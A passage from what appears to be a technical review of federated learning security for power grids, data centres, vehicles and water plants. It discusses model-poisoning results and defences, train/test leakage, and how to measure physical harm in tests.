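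In this defence, each site sends its power use $p$, a random number $\gamma$ and an encrypted copy of $\gamma+\pi p$, where only the utility knows $\pi$. This description omits the masks that hide the values. If $p=100$, $\gamma=7$ and $\pi=10$, the encrypted value is 1,007. If an attacker on the network changes $p$ to 120, the utility calculates $7+10\times120=1{,}207$, which doesn't match 1,007. In 50 trials for each error size and attack pattern, the check caught every error of at least 1 kW. It raised no false alarms in 200 runs without an attack.

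But the check only compares a site's messages with one another. A compromised data centre that starts from a false $p$ of 120 also encrypts 1,207, so its messages agree and pass the check. To catch the false value, the utility would need an independent measurement, such as a reading from a meter at the site's grid connection.

Liu and colleagues tested poisoned training separately. The attackers either multiplied their model's parameters by −4 or added random noise. In the defended version, each site accepted the shared model only if it appeared to help. The table gives $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always using the average, and negative for worse ones.

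| Attack | FedAvg | Defended version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.980 |
| One of five sites multiplies by −4 | 0.070 | 0.976 |
| Two of five sites multiply by −4 | −10.41 | 0.977 |
| One of five sites adds noise | −0.640 | 0.976 |

The FedAvg scores make sense if the honest models are similar, because one attacker's $-4\theta$ then cancels the four honest sites' combined $4\theta$ and leaves a model close to zero. Two attackers reverse the model's sign. Liu and colleagues measure the damage against a baseline of 0.980, but that is the defended version's score without an attack. FedAvg averaged only 0.75 before any attack.

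The paper's explanation of why the defence works is doubtful. The attackers corrupted the shared model in every round, yet three of the sites accepted nearly every update, as they had without an attack. A likelier reason is that each accepted update changes a site's model only slightly. By the paper's formulas, it moves the model by at most about 4% of the largest gap so far between that model and the shared one, and each round also includes 800 local training steps. A tester could check this by keeping the small steps and switching off the acceptance test.

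The study does not convert the poisoning results into physical units, and $R^2$ is a poor guide to physical effects. Without an attack, schedules based on FedAvg came within 0.07% of the best possible cost and those based on the defended version within 0.08%, despite the large difference in $R^2$. To measure the harm from poisoning, a tester would have to run the poisoned models through the scheduling program, and should record the imbalance as well as the cost because a schedule that underestimates demand can look cheap.

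### Vehicles

A car's components exchange messages over an internal network called the Controller Area Network (CAN). *Evaluating the Impact of Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on CAN Intrusion Detection* (Digregorio, Cainazzo and colleagues, 2025) compared a federated intrusion detector for this network with a centrally trained one, measuring detection and communication overhead.

*Cybersecurity Threats in Connected and Automated Vehicles based Federated Learning Systems* (2021) found that moving vehicles could use their mobility and wireless links to poison a model trained with standard federated learning, and it left defences to later work. *Defense via Behavior Attestation against Attacks in Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) proposes a defence based on vehicles' behaviour. *Distributed Federated Learning for Vehicular Network Security* (2025) considers the benefits of federated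 anomaly detection and the attacks on it. A test for vehicles should let attackers choose where and when they connect, because a fixed set of simulated clients leaves out this advantage.

### Near-copies in the training and test data

Hoque and colleagues also showed how much a grid detector's score can change with the way the data is split into training and test sets. They cut recordings of normal operation and five types of attack into 1,529 half-second windows. The table gives the F1 score averaged over the six classes.

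| Division of the data | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Windows shuffled at random | 0.96 |
| Whole blocks of time kept together | 0.93 |
| Training on earlier data, testing on the next block, at eight points | 0.88 |
| Training on the first 75%, testing on the last 25% | 0.80 |

As in the water-plant record, neighbouring windows are nearly identical. Keeping blocks together stops most of these near-copies from appearing in both the training and test data, and testing on later data also shows the effect of changing conditions. All five types of model did worse on later data. A network that took five successive windows as input had the highest score on shuffled data, 0.99, and the largest drop, to 0.87 on later data.

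Even the lowest score may be too high. Each attack type came from a separate recording, so the detector could have learned to recognise the recording instead of the attack. Splitting each recording by time cannot rule this out. A better test would use several recordings of each attack and keep at least one of them out of training.

In a federated test, near-copies in the data can make both the defence and the detector look better than they are. If the tester assigns windows from one recording to clients at random, honest clients hold almost the same data, so a poisoned update stands out. A defence such as WeiDetect gains a further advantage if the server's validation data come from the same recordings.

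The tester should therefore split the record by time before dividing it among clients, and give each client a whole site or a continuous period. The server's trusted data should come from an earlier period. Running the defence on later data with only honest clients would also show whether it treats changed conditions as an attack.

### Coverage by type of evidence

| Evidence | False readings or commands | Poisoned training | Cost or time measured |
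|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated data | Li and colleagues; Keçeci; Liu and colleagues | Liu and colleagues | Dispatch cost, imbalance and 0.61 seconds per scheduling run for the data centres |
| Replayed records | Hoque and colleagues (not federated) | Sameera K. M. and colleagues; Soomro and colleagues; the water-plant study | Server time for WeiDetect, detection delay for SecureDyn-FL, proof time for the water plants |
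| Hardware in the loop or real-time testbed | *Resilient Control of Networked Microgrids using Vertical Federated Reinforcement Learning* | None found in a brief search | Voltage response over time |
| Operating plant | None found in a brief search | None found in a brief search | None found in a brief search |

A hardware-in-the-loop test connects real control equipment to a simulated plant. The tests on drones and device clusters used real computers but no physical process, so they do not count as hardware in the loop. The search for tests on operating plants, physical vehicles and electricity theft was incomplete, so it may have missed some.

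The time measurements do not yet show that a defence can meet a plant's deadlines. WeiDetect took 0.08 to 0.23 seconds on the server, compared with about one second for MultiKrum. But MultiKrum had only 190 pairs of clients to compare, since there were 20 clients, and the network was tiny, so its time probably reflects the code. On a PC processor, SecureDyn-FL's reported detection delay was 2.14 seconds, compared with 4.82 for FedAvg. An operator would have to repeat these measurements on the plant's own equipment. The data-centre schedule is less demanding, because the utility has until the next day.

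### Obstacles and sound substitutes

Recordings of attacks are scarce. Hoque and colleagues say that records of network traffic with matching physical measurements are rare, and the recordings in their main dataset last only minutes. Operators cannot safely make more recordings by attacking a grid that supplies customers.

The data are also hard to share. Li and colleagues point to legal and institutional boundaries between regional grid operators, and Quan, Pathirana and colleagues (2025), in *Federated Learning for Cyber Physical Systems*, note that devices may belong to several owners under different rules. These obstacles are a reason to use federated learning, but they stop outsiders from checking it. There may also be few sites to test. With five data centres, a single attacker makes up 20% of the clients, so a tester cannot study a share of 5%.

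When the equations are well known, as they are for power flow, simulating the physical effect of a false reading is a sound substitute for measuring it. But Hoque and colleagues point out that an attack designed on a simplified linear model of the grid may not escape detection in the full model. Simulated data are weaker evidence about false alarms, because real sensors drift and fail in ways the simulator may leave out.

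Replayed records contain real noise and faults, so they are suitable for testing whether poisoning causes a detector to miss anomalies. Testing a controller requires a simulator, preferably with the real control equipment attached, because a recorded plant cannot react to a different command. Splitting one plant's record into ten clients, as in the water-plant study, is a poor substitute for using records from ten plants.

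A tester can combine these substitutes to measure the physical harm from poisoning. The tester trains the detector on replayed records, once with honest clients and once with malicious ones. Each version then monitors a simulated plant, both in normal operation and while an attacker sends false readings. The tester records missed attacks, false alarms, cost and energy imbalance in all four runs. If the poisoned detector performs as well as the clean one in normal operation but misses the false readings, the difference in cost and imbalance between the two runs under attack is the harm caused by the poisoning.
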